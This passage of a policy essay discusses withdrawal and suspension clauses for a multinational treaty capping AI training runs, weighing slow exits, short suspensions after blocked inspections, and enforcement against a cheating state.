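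Scher and colleagues hold the second view, which makes their twelve-month withdrawal period more reasonable than it first appears. Their draft answers cheating with pressure on the cheater, and if necessary with sabotage or force. A complying state that left would only give the others one more country to watch. The approach is consistent but demanding, because the complying parties would have to be willing to attack a nuclear power's data centres if other measures failed. If they were not, B could continue its training run while A spent a year dismantling its chips.

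A slow exit also has good reasons behind it that do not depend on either view. In the five-state treaty, an intelligence report that looks alarming in the first week may have an innocent explanation by the sixth. A state that can leave in two weeks can also threaten to leave in every unrelated dispute. If all five can leave that quickly, each has to keep a large training run ready in case another leaves first, and some of the benefit of the cap is lost even while everyone observes it. In Gan's simulation, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 27% after a twelve-month mutual pause with continued safety research. Those figures come from the scenario's assumptions, but if they were even roughly right, a race started by mistake would usually be worse than a few weeks' disadvantage.

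A slow exit makes it harder for a state to leave the treaty out of impatience, but it does little for a party whose rival is already cheating. The five states could require six or twelve months' notice for permanent withdrawal, but allow a short, limited suspension of the cap within about two weeks if another state has blocked an inspection. A could no longer leave permanently at short notice, but it could respond quickly to a blocked inspection, which is the conduct that most justifies a response.

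The two periods would need to be linked, because otherwise a party could avoid the withdrawal rules by renewing a temporary suspension indefinitely. Russia's suspension of New START lasted until the treaty expired. An AI agreement could end each suspension after 60 days unless the panel found that B was still refusing access. After a year, A would have to return to the cap or give notice of withdrawal. If B had refused access for that long, little of the agreement might remain, but the other parties would know whether A or B had ended it.
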